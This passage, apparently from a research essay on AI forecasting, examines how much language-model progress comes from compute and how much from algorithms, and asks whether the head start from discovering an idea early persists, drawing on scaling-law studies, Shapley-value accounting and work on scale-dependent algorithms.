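S&P Global (2026) describes a cycle in which investment rises until the next project no longer earns more than it costs to finance, then falls for a while. The big cloud companies have become more vulnerable to a downturn because they have less spare cash. Fitzgerald calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had $62 billion left after operating costs and capital spending in the year to September 2026, 70% less than a year earlier. S&P Global Ratings expects the six companies in its forecast to spend more than they take in in both 2026 and 2027.

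In a downturn, companies would first stop placing new orders and cancel contracts that are cheap to exit. Chips already on order would keep arriving, so compute might grow almost as planned for a year or so. The larger effect would come later, when fewer new factories and data centers opened because orders had stopped.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate how long a slowdown in compute growth could delay AI capabilities. They measure capabilities by METR's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks an AI agent can complete with a given reliability, based on how long those tasks take a person. In their model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. They apply the model to an OpenAI spending projection in which compute grows more slowly from about 2028. Under that projection, agents that can complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability arrive in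 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

The model has no term for research labor, so it leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up research enough to offset slower hardware growth. The exact dates are less useful than the size of the delay, because the forecast was made in 2025. Still, a lasting change in compute growth can move dates by years, while the estimates for ChatGPT are in weeks.

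Spending growth will probably slow even without a crash. If the four companies' spending kept growing by 70% a year from $730 billion in 2026, it would reach about $6 trillion in 2030. A result that brings spending forward now also means companies run out of money to add sooner, which supports part of Christiano's argument. But if powerful AI arrives before spending levels off, the slowdown will come too late to offset the earlier speedup.

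## How much progress comes from algorithms and how much from compute

If growth in spending slows, AI developers will have to rely more on better algorithms. How much this slows progress will depend on how much compute and algorithms each contribute. The split also matters for head starts, because someone who learns that compute has produced most of the progress may conclude that finding an algorithm early hardly matters. Published estimates imply that algorithms account for anywhere from about 5% to about half of progress, depending on the period and the method.

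### How researchers divide the credit

Suppose a researcher has a list of language models with the release date, training compute and loss of each. The simple scaling law, L = a × C⁻ᵇ, has no date in it. To measure algorithmic progress, the researcher adds one:

L = a × (C × e^(gt))^(−b)

Here t is the date in years and g is the rate at which algorithms improve, so C × e^(gt) is effective compute. In logarithms, this becomes

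ln L = ln a − b × ln C − b × g × t

The researcher then looks for the values of a, b and g that best fit the list. Roughly speaking, the researcher can estimate b by comparing models from the same year that used different amounts of compute, and the date effect, b × g, by comparing models from different years that used similar amounts. Dividing the date effect by b gives g. Anything that lowers the loss over time at the same compute counts as algorithmic progress, including better data.

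Dividing the credit for an improvement between compute and algorithms is tricky because a better algorithm may help little with a small amount of compute and a lot with a large amount. A common solution is to use Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among people who produced it together. The researcher calculates how much each factor adds when it is introduced first and when it is introduced last, then averages the two.

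Example – Sharing 60 points between compute and an algorithm

An old model scores 20 on a test. A new model, with more compute and a better algorithm, scores 80.

| | Old algorithm | New algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Old compute | 20 | 30 |
| New compute | 50 | 80 |

If compute comes first, it adds 30 points and the algorithm then adds another 30. If the algorithm comes first, it adds 10 points and compute then adds 50. Averaged over the two orders, compute adds 40 points and the algorithm adds 20, so compute gets two thirds of the credit.

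Usually nobody has built the two models in between, which score 30 and 50 here, so the researcher has to calculate their scores from the fitted equation. Any error in the equation carries over into the shares.

### The baseline from 2012 to 2023

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, applied this approach to more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. The evaluations measure how well each model predicts text from Wikipedia or Penn Treebank, an older standard collection. They used a scaling law with separate terms for model size and amount of data, each with its own date effect. They tested how well about 90 versions of it predicted the results of models left out of the fit.

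Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, a gain of 2.8 times a year. The uncertainty is large, and the conference version of their paper gives a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months for the halving time, which means a yearly gain of anywhere from 64 times down to 1.5 times.

The central estimate implies that better algorithms from 2014 to 2023 were equivalent to using about 22,000 times more compute. The physical compute used for training grew about a millionfold over the same period. Counted in doublings, physical compute accounts for nearly three fifths of the growth in effective compute. No pair of models in the data directly shows a 22,000-fold gain, because nobody in 2014 trained a model large enough for the comparison.

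The Shapley calculation is more favorable to compute. It assigns 60% to 95% of the improvement to larger models and more data, and 5% to 40% to algorithms. Between a neural network from 2012 and one from 2016, algorithms get about 41% of the credit. Between an early Transformer from 2018 and GPT-3, they get only about 7%. (The Transformer is the network design behind today's leading language models.)

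Ho and colleagues found no clear slowdown in algorithmic research after 2018, so they think this drop more likely came from rapid growth in spending on compute. Shares can also differ a lot between fields. In image classification, Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* attributes about 45% of progress to compute, 45% to algorithms and 10% to more data.

### When companies choose their compute after seeing their algorithms

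The method assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given time. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that this is false and that the differences can distort the result. A company usually tests its algorithms in small experiments before deciding how much compute and data to use for the final run, so its choice of compute depends partly on the quality of its algorithms, which the researcher estimating algorithmic progress can't see.

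The distortion can go either way. Suppose a company with excellent algorithms can beat its competitors with a modest amount of data and uses no more than that. The list then contains a very good model that used little data, which makes data look less useful than it is, so the estimate of b is too low and the estimate of algorithmic progress is too high. But if the companies with the most data also have the best algorithms, some of the improvement from algorithms is attributed to data, and the estimate of algorithmic progress is too low.

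Whitfill found a hint that the first problem is more serious. In experiments that hold the algorithm fixed, the exponent for data is about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues estimated about 0.04. The rate of algorithmic progress is the date effect divided by this exponent, so the estimated rate could be too high by a factor of about nine. If the same factor applied to Ho and colleagues' whole estimate, the compute needed for a given loss would halve every six years instead of every eight months.

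Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument because the studies differ in many other ways. In a simulation with true progress of 45% a year, the method returned 16.5% when the correlation between data and hidden algorithm quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. These figures depend on how much the simulated algorithms vary. Still, Anson Ho, the study's first author, conceded in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the criticism was potentially quite devastating.

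If Whitfill's hint is right, compute accounts for even more of the progress than the original study found. To settle the question, he recommends running experiments that vary compute and algorithms independently, or using a natural source of variation that affects a company's compute but not its algorithms.

### 809 models and the "secret sauce"

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, address part of Whitfill's objection by letting developers differ. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their training compute and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. They then fitted this equation:

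log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

The log-odds of a score p are ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), which keeps the predicted score between 0% and 100%. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds. The period effect captures methods that spread through the whole field, and the developer effect captures what one company does better than others, its "secret sauce". The model effect is whatever remains.

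The latest period, from mid-2024 to early 2025, has an effect of 0.69 relative to the first, from late 2022 to the third quarter of 2023. A tenfold increase in compute has an effect of 0.79, so shared algorithmic progress between the two periods was equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5.

The training compute of the best model grew far more, by a factor of about 5,000. Mertens and colleagues compare Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30.2% after adjustment for guessing, with GPT-4.5, which scored 84.6%:

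| Source of the improvement | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
| Shared algorithmic progress | +0.7 |
| Developer's secret sauce | +0.3 |
| Effects specific to the two models | −1.3 |
| Total (after rounding) | +2.5 |

Compute accounts for more than the entire gain. The negative figure means that GPT-4.5 got less out of its compute, compared with other OpenAI models, than Llama 2 70B did compared with other Meta models. Compute explains 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's. Mertens and colleagues put compute's share at the frontier at 80% to 90%.

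Companies don't publish the compute of their large proprietary models, so the study relies on uncertain outside estimates. If the estimate for GPT-4.5 were ten times too high, compute would contribute 2.1 instead of 2.9, which is still most of the gain, and the odd negative figure would shrink to −0.5. These figures don't account for any change to the fitted equation. When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the models that depend on outside estimates, compute remained the main driver at the frontier.

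The 7.5-fold gain is a weaker basis for forecasts. The period effect was already 0.70 in the middle period, from late 2023 to mid-2024, so the regression shows no shared progress after that. This could be chance, since there are only three periods and the margins of error are wide, but it makes any yearly rate from this study doubtful.

Below the frontier, algorithms matter much more. The compute needed for a score of about 15% fell 50-fold during the study among the major developers, and almost 8,000-fold when smaller developers are included. Efficiency also varied between companies. Microsoft needed about one sixtieth as much compute as a typical small developer to reach the same score. Even within a single company, models near the top of the efficiency range used compute about 41 times as effectively as those near the bottom.

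### GPT-5 improved on GPT-4.5 with less training compute

GPT-4.5 is the best model in that study, whose data end in March 2025. Five months later OpenAI released GPT-5, which was clearly better even though OpenAI very likely trained it with less compute.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) measure the size of the improvement in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which combines the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single scale of capability. GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5, at its highest reasoning setting, scores 2.65. The frontier had been rising by about 0.55 a year, so the difference equals about a year of normal progress. Under an equation like the one Mertens and colleagues used, all of that difference would have to come from something other than training compute.

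According to Epoch AI, most language models before September 2024 used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New methods for reasoning models then made it worthwhile to spend much more on post-training. As a rough illustration, a company that had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could now get the same performance by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training.

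This was also partly an increase in compute. Post-training had used so little of the total compute that a company could increase it many times over without making the whole training run larger. One estimate is that developers could increase it tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training would match an unchanged pretraining budget in eight months, so the advantage could not last long. Epoch AI therefore expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs with GPT-6. OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen faster since early 2026.

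Mertens and colleagues excluded reasoning models, including o1, because they had no data on the compute those models use while answering. When they added ten of them as a check, frontier progress depended less on compute, but it was still the largest factor. GPT-4.5 was also an unusual choice of frontier model, since most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, according to Epoch AI.

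*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also estimates algorithmic progress, and its estimate includes some reasoning models. Ho, Denain and colleagues used three generations of Meta's Llama models to work out how much capability rises with compute when the training recipe stays the same. They counted any further improvement at the frontier as algorithmic. They found that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. They also found that if training compute stopped growing, capability would still rise by about 0.3 a year on the paper's scale, a little over half the frontier's actual rise of 0.55 a year.

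The estimate is very uncertain because it depends on only 12 Llama models. Estimates from the three generations range from no improvement to a 50-fold improvement each year. Even so, the result suggests that the 80% to 90% share for compute does not hold in the era of reasoning models.

### Better data or better models

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ran the kind of experiment Whitfill had asked for. They took published model recipes and public collections of training text from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on different combinations, such as an old recipe with new data, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Because they chose the compute themselves, a company's decisions could not bias the result.

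With a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and better model recipes by a factor of 3.7. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, since adding their separate effects explained 88% of the variation in scores. Together they cut the compute needed by a factor of about 44 in six years, or 1.9 a year, which is slower than the factor of 2.8 a year in the 2012–2023 study.

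A later version of DeepSeek-V3 took about 380,000 times as much training compute as the largest of these models, and the result may not hold at that scale. Patel and Han expect careful filtering of data to help small models most, because a large model has the capacity to also learn from lower-quality text. Developers of large models also need so much text that they can't discard most of it.

The small runs probably also underestimate the value of model research, because much of this research keeps large training runs from failing or becoming too slow to be practical. A method that keeps training stable on 100,000 chips may save almost no compute on a few chips, but without it a company could not use the rest of the 100,000.

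Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, used published work to reach a similar view of model improvements. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he accepts that the switch to the Transformer was very important. Apart from that, he guesses that improvements to the core learning algorithm have saved less than a factor of ten since 2018, or about 30% a year. His first guess was a factor of 3 to 5, not counting the Transformer or a later correction to the balance between model size and data. He raised it after readers suggested methods he had left out.

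Byrnes considers the eight-month halving time largely an artifact. Suppose the Transformer needs a fifth as much compute as the older design in a 2018-sized training run and a fiftieth as much in a 2025-sized run. If companies only train larger Transformers between those years, the standard method would show tenfold algorithmic progress even though nobody had improved the algorithm. He draws on the paper *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which concludes that growth in compute may explain most of the measured gains.

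He also thinks Dario Amodei's estimate of about fourfold progress a year counts some gains twice. For example, a company runs its chips at 60% of their top speed. It buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and the speed drops to 40%. Its engineers then get it back to 60%. This work is valuable, but an analyst who counts it as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain and also counts the new chips at full value will overestimate the total progress.

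As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small language model that costs $73 to train and matches GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 in 2019. He suggests that the 600-fold saving could consist of these parts:

| Source | Saving |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 times |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 times |
| Software tuned to the hardware | 2.5 times |
| Better data | 8 times |

Excluding hardware, the saving is 100-fold in seven years, or about 1.9 times a year, which happens to match the experiment by Patel and Han. However, the breakdown is Byrnes's guess, and he says he has no experience of training language models. His argument covers only efficiency, so it leaves out changes such as RLHF and reasoning, which let models do new things.

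Byrnes connects the question to an older disagreement. One side, which he loosely associates with Christiano, thinks that people working on a machine learning problem soon get close to the best efficiency their data and hardware allow. The other side expects a huge number of improvements that take thousands of person-years of research to find. Byrnes thinks the history of language models somewhat favors the first view. If he is right, there are fewer large efficiency gains for anyone to find early within the current approach, though a new approach could still bring them.

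### Why costs fall faster than the frontier improves

Estimates of how fast the price of a given level of performance falls tend to be much higher. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) finds that the price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives the example of GPQA Diamond, an exam in PhD-level science. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents a question.

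This is the price of using a model, not of training one, and it also falls when chips get cheaper or competition reduces profit margins. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) find that prices fell 5- to 10-fold a year. To isolate the effect of better algorithms, they looked only at models that anyone can download and run, and subtracted the effect of cheaper hardware. The remaining decline was about threefold a year.

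The training compute developers need to match a score that another model has already reached can also fall very quickly. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher (2025) found the most compute-efficient models so far for each of several scores and measured how quickly the compute requirement fell. The median was a 16-fold drop per year, and an average weighted by his own judgment was about 60-fold.

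The Chinese developer Qwen released two models about seven and a half months apart. The second outperformed the first with about a tenth of the training compute. But the second was a reasoning model that produced many more tokens for each answer, so some of the compute moved from training to use.

Followers can cut costs faster than leaders can advance, for several reasons:

- They can use distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute.
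- They know that the result is possible, and may know roughly how the leader achieved it.
- They can aim at benchmarks that already exist, which may raise scores more than it raises general ability.
- The first model to reach a score may have been wasteful, so a more efficient competitor released a week later looks like a breakthrough.

Some of Scher's results are implausible for this last reason. One score gives a rate of about 30,000-fold a year and another only about twofold. In the comments on the post, Rohin Shah objected to this sensitivity and thought the estimates were too high, though he agreed that threefold was too low for catching up. Scher's overall guess is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

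| Source | What it measures | Improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining compute for a given loss, 2012–2023 | 2.8 times |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Training compute for a given capability, judged from frontier models | 6 times |
| Patel and Han | Training compute for small models with public methods and data | 1.9 times |
| Scher | Training compute needed to match an earlier score | 16 to 60 times |
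| Gundlach and colleagues | Price of use, without the effect of cheaper hardware | 3 times |
| Roodman | Price of use, all causes | 13 times |

Based on most of this evidence, Ho guessed in February 2026 that software improvements, including post-training and data, were reducing the training compute needed for a given capability about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. Estimates at the frontier matter most for predicting when powerful AI will first arrive, because matching existing models with less compute does not necessarily bring better ones closer.

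### Why a small share does not mean that head starts wash out

Studies of past progress divide the credit among factors, but a safety researcher wants to know what would have happened if one discovery had come later. A factor with a small share of the credit can still have a large effect. In the example with the 60-point gain, the algorithm gets a third of the credit, but without it the new model would have scored 50 instead of 80, losing half of the gain. Without the extra compute, five sixths of the gain would have disappeared. These losses add up to more than the whole gain because each factor makes the other more useful.

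Some methods let companies train on many more chips. A regression also attributes most of the resulting improvement to compute, even though the companies could not have used that compute without the methods.

Even a small contribution from algorithms can take a long time to replace with compute. Mertens and colleagues measured a 7.5-fold gain from shared algorithmic progress, which is modest compared with a 5,000-fold rise in compute. If compute grows fourfold a year, making up for the loss of that gain would take about 17 months.

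In the simple model, the time a single idea saves depends on the combined growth of algorithms and compute, not on algorithms' share of it. An idea that doubles efficiency saves ln 2 / ln(gA × gC) years, where gA and gC are the yearly growth factors for algorithms and compute. If algorithms improve threefold a year and compute grows fourfold, algorithms account for 44% of the growth in effective compute, counted in doublings. If algorithms improve 1.2-fold and compute grows tenfold, algorithms account for 7%. Effective compute grows 12-fold a year in both cases, so the idea saves 3.3 months in both.

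Whether the saved time lasts depends mainly on what other researchers would have done, which does not appear in the data at all.

Example – Two histories with the same shares

In both histories, companies release the same models on the same dates, with the same compute and the same scores. In the first, several groups are always working on the same ideas, and each discovery comes about three weeks before someone else would have made it. In the second, nobody else would have made any of the discoveries for ten years.

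A researcher who fits an equation to either history will attribute the same share of progress to algorithms. But if the group that discovered a doubling in efficiency had never existed, models would have arrived at most three weeks late in the first history, and 3.3 months late for most of the following decade in the second.

A large algorithmic share of past progress wouldn't imply long head starts. Even if algorithms had produced 90% of that progress, each discovery could still have come only three weeks before someone else made the same one.

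An average rate also hides large differences between ideas. Ho and colleagues estimate that the Transformer was worth a 7.2-fold increase in compute, with an interval from 3.3 to 46. They also estimate that effective compute grew about 14-fold a year between 2014 and 2023, so the Transformer's gain equaled about nine months of growth. If another group would have invented the Transformer three months later, no model could have been delayed by more than three months without the original invention. If it would have taken another group two years, some models could have been delayed by about nine months, even though compute contributed more than algorithms over the whole period.

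## Ideas that only pay off at large compute scale

A single figure for an idea, such as the 7.2-fold gain from the Transformer, is accurate only if the idea saves the same share of compute in every training run. Some ideas save little or nothing in a small run but a great deal in a large one. If someone finds such an idea before companies have enough chips to benefit from it, little changes until the chips arrive, so when the idea starts to matter depends largely on the hardware schedule.

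### How a gain can grow with compute

As before, f(C) is the compute-equivalent gain when the old method needs compute C.

Example – A gain that doubles with every tenfold increase in compute

Suppose an idea saves nothing at 10²² FLOP, and its gain doubles each time C grows tenfold, so f(C) is roughly (C ÷ 10²²)^0.3. The largest training run starts at 10²² FLOP and grows fourfold a year, and nothing else improves. If nobody else ever finds the idea, the discovery has these effects:

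| Compute the old method needs | Gain | Compute the new method needs | Date without the idea | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 1 | 10²² FLOP | today | none |
| 10²³ FLOP | 2 | 5 × 10²² FLOP | 1.7 years from now | 6 months |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 4 | 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP | 3.3 years from now | 12 months |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 8 | 1.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 5 years from now | 18 months |

The benefit of finding the idea a year before other researchers would have depends on when the discovery happens. If it happens today, no model arrives more than 3.6 months early, because training runs stay too small that year for the idea to help much. If it happens four years from now, some models arrive a full year early, because the largest run is 256 times bigger than today's and the idea is immediately worth a factor of about 11.

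### What small experiments can account for

The most direct measurements of f(C) come from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. A team at MIT wanted to know which inventions lay behind the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that Ho and colleagues had estimated. They began with ablations, in which a researcher replaces one part of a model with an older version and measures how much more compute the model then needs to reach the same loss. With a Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, they found these gains:

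| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Normalizing (rescaling) the numbers before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| A newer optimizer, the rule that adjusts the parameters during training | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding, a better way to represent the order of the tokens | 1.44 |
| A newer activation function, the simple formula inside each artificial neuron | 1.17 |
| A different schedule for the size of the adjustments | under 1.05 |

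Researchers often multiply gains like these to estimate their combined effect, but the MIT team found that this overstates it. When they reversed every change in the table except the optimizer, the model needed 1.33 times as much compute, although multiplying the separate gains gave an estimate of 3.55 times. They also compared a modern Transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a leading design for language models before the Transformer. The Transformer's measured advantage was 7.9 times, compared with an estimate of 21.7 times from multiplying the gains.

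The team compares this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine might run even worse there than it did in a Model T, so a test that swaps only the engine overstates the modern engine's value. An idea that does well when tested alone may therefore bring dates forward by less once developers combine it with everything else they use.

Adding published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture of experts raises the total to about 76 times. (A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, so it can have many parameters without using them all for each token.) That still leaves most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained, so the team looked for gains that grow with scale.

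### From the LSTM to the Transformer

They trained Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million, and fitted a scaling law to the best results of each design:

L − 1.9 = A × C⁻ᵇ

Here 1.9 is the estimated minimum loss for any model. The exponent b was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. Setting the two losses equal makes f(C) proportional to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28. The Transformer's advantage therefore nearly doubles each time the LSTM's compute grows tenfold.

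The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach a loss of 4.4. Extrapolating the trend to the training runs of 2017, when researchers at Google introduced the Transformer, gives a factor of about 77.

Most other changes had little effect on the scaling exponent. A Transformer without the later improvements had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern Transformer's, and the choice of optimizer also made little difference.

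### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

The other large gain that depends on scale came from correcting earlier advice on how to divide compute between model size and training data. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to use most of any extra compute for larger models, so ten times the compute would mean about 5.4 times as many parameters and 1.9 times as much data. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' correction, usually called Chinchilla scaling, both grow by a factor of about 3.2.

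The MIT team calculated how much compute the older recipe wastes, assuming the Chinchilla scaling law is correct. Their formula gives almost no waste at 10¹⁹ FLOP, a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and about 18 at 10²⁴. Kaplan and colleagues worked with small models, where the two recipes perform about equally well. Anyone who corrected the recipe then would have gained very little until training runs grew.

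The calculation shows what a developer following the older recipe would lose. It is unclear how many developers actually followed it.

### Adding up a decade of progress

At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the team's figure for the compute of notable models in 2023, the pieces combine as follows:

| Change | Gain | Share of the total, counted in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, trained with the Kaplan recipe | 352 times | 72% |
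| Kaplan recipe to Chinchilla recipe | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Mixture of experts and the smaller changes | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Total, after rounding | 3,360 times | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the gain. A factor of about 6.5 in Ho and colleagues' estimate remains unexplained. Better data, better tokenizers, many small inventions or errors in the fitted exponents could explain it.

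In a training run of only 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same inventions might save a factor of 20. The team notes that Moore's law would bring a larger improvement, 32-fold, over ten years. A small developer may therefore have gained more from cheaper chips than from a decade of better algorithms.

The experiments took three days on eight GPUs. Epoch AI objects that the reconstruction extends their trend over about five orders of magnitude of compute, and that scale dependence may itself change with scale. The total is also very sensitive to the two exponents. Keeping the measured result at 10¹⁶ FLOP and changing the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction lowers the total to 485 times or raises it to 35,860 times. Better tuning of the LSTMs could also narrow the gap, since researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers but very little time on LSTMs.

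The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain in every version of this test, so the evidence that a few such ideas mattered most is stronger than the evidence for the exact figure of 3,360.

It may even understate the role of scale, because the team counted mixture of experts as a constant factor of 2. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two later studies in which the gain grows with compute, though their estimates of its size differ widely. One estimates a factor of 7 at 10²² FLOP, and the other a factor of 20 at only 10²⁰.

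Better data remains a competing explanation. Epoch AI thinks it more easily explains why models improved in the year before its article, even though training compute grew little.

### Sorting ideas by whether they need scale

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Sanderson, Foley and colleagues sorted well-known inventions into two groups. Compute-independent ideas help about equally at low and high compute, while compute-dependent ideas help a lot at high compute but do little, or even harm, at low compute. They estimated most gains from the original publications, then tested some of the ideas on models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters.

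Several of the ideas change attention, the part of a Transformer that relates each token to the others. Sparse attention skips most pairs of tokens, and multi-query attention stores less information about earlier tokens. FlashAttention does the same calculation as ordinary attention but moves less data inside the chip.

| Idea | Group | Gain estimated from publications | Measured, 50 million parameters | Measured, 110 million parameters |
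|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Dependent | 20–50 | not tested | not tested |
| Mixture of experts | Dependent | 7–11 | not tested | not tested |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 4.8–7 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | about 1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.7 | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| FlashAttention | Independent | about 1 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
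| The last three together | Independent | not estimated | 3.48 | 1.80 |

A gain below 1 means the model with the idea needed more compute than the model without it. FlashAttention has a gain of about 1 because it does not reduce the number of operations, but it cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320.

The publications support the view that the largest gains need scale, but the experiments add little evidence for it. The larger model was only about twice the size of the smaller one, and neither compute-dependent idea had a measured gain above 1 at either size. Two of the measured gains also conflict with the published losses. Sparse attention and multi-query attention both reached a lower loss than the baseline in the larger model, so their gains should be at least 1 under the paper's own definition.

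The combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent ideas also changed as the model grew, falling from 3.48 to 1.80. Some of these ideas may help much less at the frontier than in a university's experiments.

Multi-query attention counts as compute-dependent mainly because of its benefits after training. In the original 2019 tests, it made one part of text generation about 12 times faster, and saving memory became more important as models grew. A commenter on *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* argued that it may have helped small models too, at a time when few people cared about generation speed.

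The same commenter pointed out that researchers first found the Transformer, mixture of experts and multi-query attention with about 10¹⁹ FLOP or less, roughly an hour on one H100. The largest training runs at the time of the comment used around ten million times as much. Researchers can therefore find a scale-dependent idea long before it becomes useful. Mixture of experts is an extreme case, since the basic idea dates from 1991, but a head start of more than 25 years did little for language models until the hardware existed. Compute was only part of the reason for the delay, because developers of very large models also needed ways to balance the work among the experts and spread them over many chips.

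### DeepSeek-V3 and restricted hardware

DeepSeek-V3 may look like a counterexample. American export controls kept DeepSeek from buying the best chips, yet its model matched or outperformed Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. According to *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), DeepSeek's final training run used 2.788 million hours on H800 chips, while Meta's used 30.84 million hours, about 11 times as many, on the more powerful H100. Josephson attributes the result to lower-precision arithmetic, mixture of experts, and a form of attention that needs less memory.

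The factor of 11 is only a rough measure of better algorithms, since the two companies used different data and chips. It also counts chip-hours rather than operations, and low-precision arithmetic lets a chip do more operations per hour. An earlier DeepSeek mixture-of-experts model matched Meta's Llama 2 7B with 40% of the compute, a reduction by a factor of only 2.5. The rest of the reduction for DeepSeek-V3 may have come from its larger scale, the other methods or differences in data.

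DeepSeek's hardware was restricted, but it still had a lot of compute. Its training run was thousands of times larger than the 10²⁰ FLOP at which Forethought's sources already report gains from mixture of experts. This shows that a company can benefit greatly from scale-dependent ideas without the best chips, as long as it has enough lesser ones. It is not evidence that the same ideas would have produced a strong model in 2018.

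### Davidson's reply: how often does anyone measure?

Byrnes's Transformer example showed how a researcher can mistake the growing gain from an old idea for new discoveries. The MIT team gives another example, a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts Transformers. Their efficiency rises by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but does not rise at all when the same models are measured against an ordinary Transformer, using the team's constant factor of 2.

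Davidson accepts this but thinks it has little effect on the figures that AI companies use. He was asking whether software alone could drive an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve themselves with little new hardware, so a gain that depends on growing compute should not count in full. The share of measured progress that comes from such gains depends on the time between measurements and how much training compute grows in that time.

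Example – Measuring one year of progress in two ways

In Davidson's invented example, a company trains its best model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. With the 2025 algorithms, it would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model, so the measured gain from better algorithms is about 3.3×.

To remove the effect of growing compute, the company also trains a model with the 2026 algorithms and only 10²⁵ FLOP. With the 2025 algorithms, it would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match this model. The gain at constant compute is therefore a factor of 2.5.

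The difference is modest because the 2025 algorithms already include every older idea. If the company adopted mixture of experts in 2020, both sets of algorithms benefit as its gain grows, so the comparison excludes that growth. A researcher who compares 2026 models with 2012 algorithms counts all of that growth as algorithmic progress.

Davidson is guessing that companies measure progress this way, and the size of the correction depends on numbers he invented. He wants companies to publish the results of training their new algorithms at the previous year's scale, which would replace the guess with a measurement.

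His reasoning also implies that scale dependence has a limited effect on a head start. Training compute might grow fourfold in the year between an early discovery and its rediscovery, but with the MIT team's exponents for the Transformer, the gain would grow only about 1.5-fold. An idea that helps little at today's scale will probably still help little next year, while one that already saves a factor of 5 in compute brings most of its benefit immediately.

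### Which head starts this cancels

An idea that needs large compute simply pays off later, so the head start from finding it early still washes out only if someone else finds it by the time the compute arrives. If nobody does, the discovery can shift later dates more than it shifted early ones, as in the 18-month row of the first example.

Forethought suggests that scale-dependent ideas will tend to be rediscovered because their advantage becomes larger and easier to notice as compute grows. If nobody had invented the Transformer, even a badly built one would be obviously better than an LSTM at the scale of 2026, so researchers would need less skill to recognize its value than they did in 2017. Keeping such an idea secret may therefore only delay it until it produces a bigger jump in performance.

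A head start is most likely to wash out when the idea needs much more compute than anyone has. If a researcher finds such an idea five years before it is useful, and others would have found it three years later, the head start changes almost nothing. A head start does not wash out in this way if the idea needs scale but already works at today's frontier, because companies can use it in their next training run.

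Simple tricks that work at every scale can also be used without waiting for new hardware, so they save time until others find them. Most save only a little. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, the 1.33-fold gain from reversing four of the MIT team's changes together equals about six weeks of that growth.

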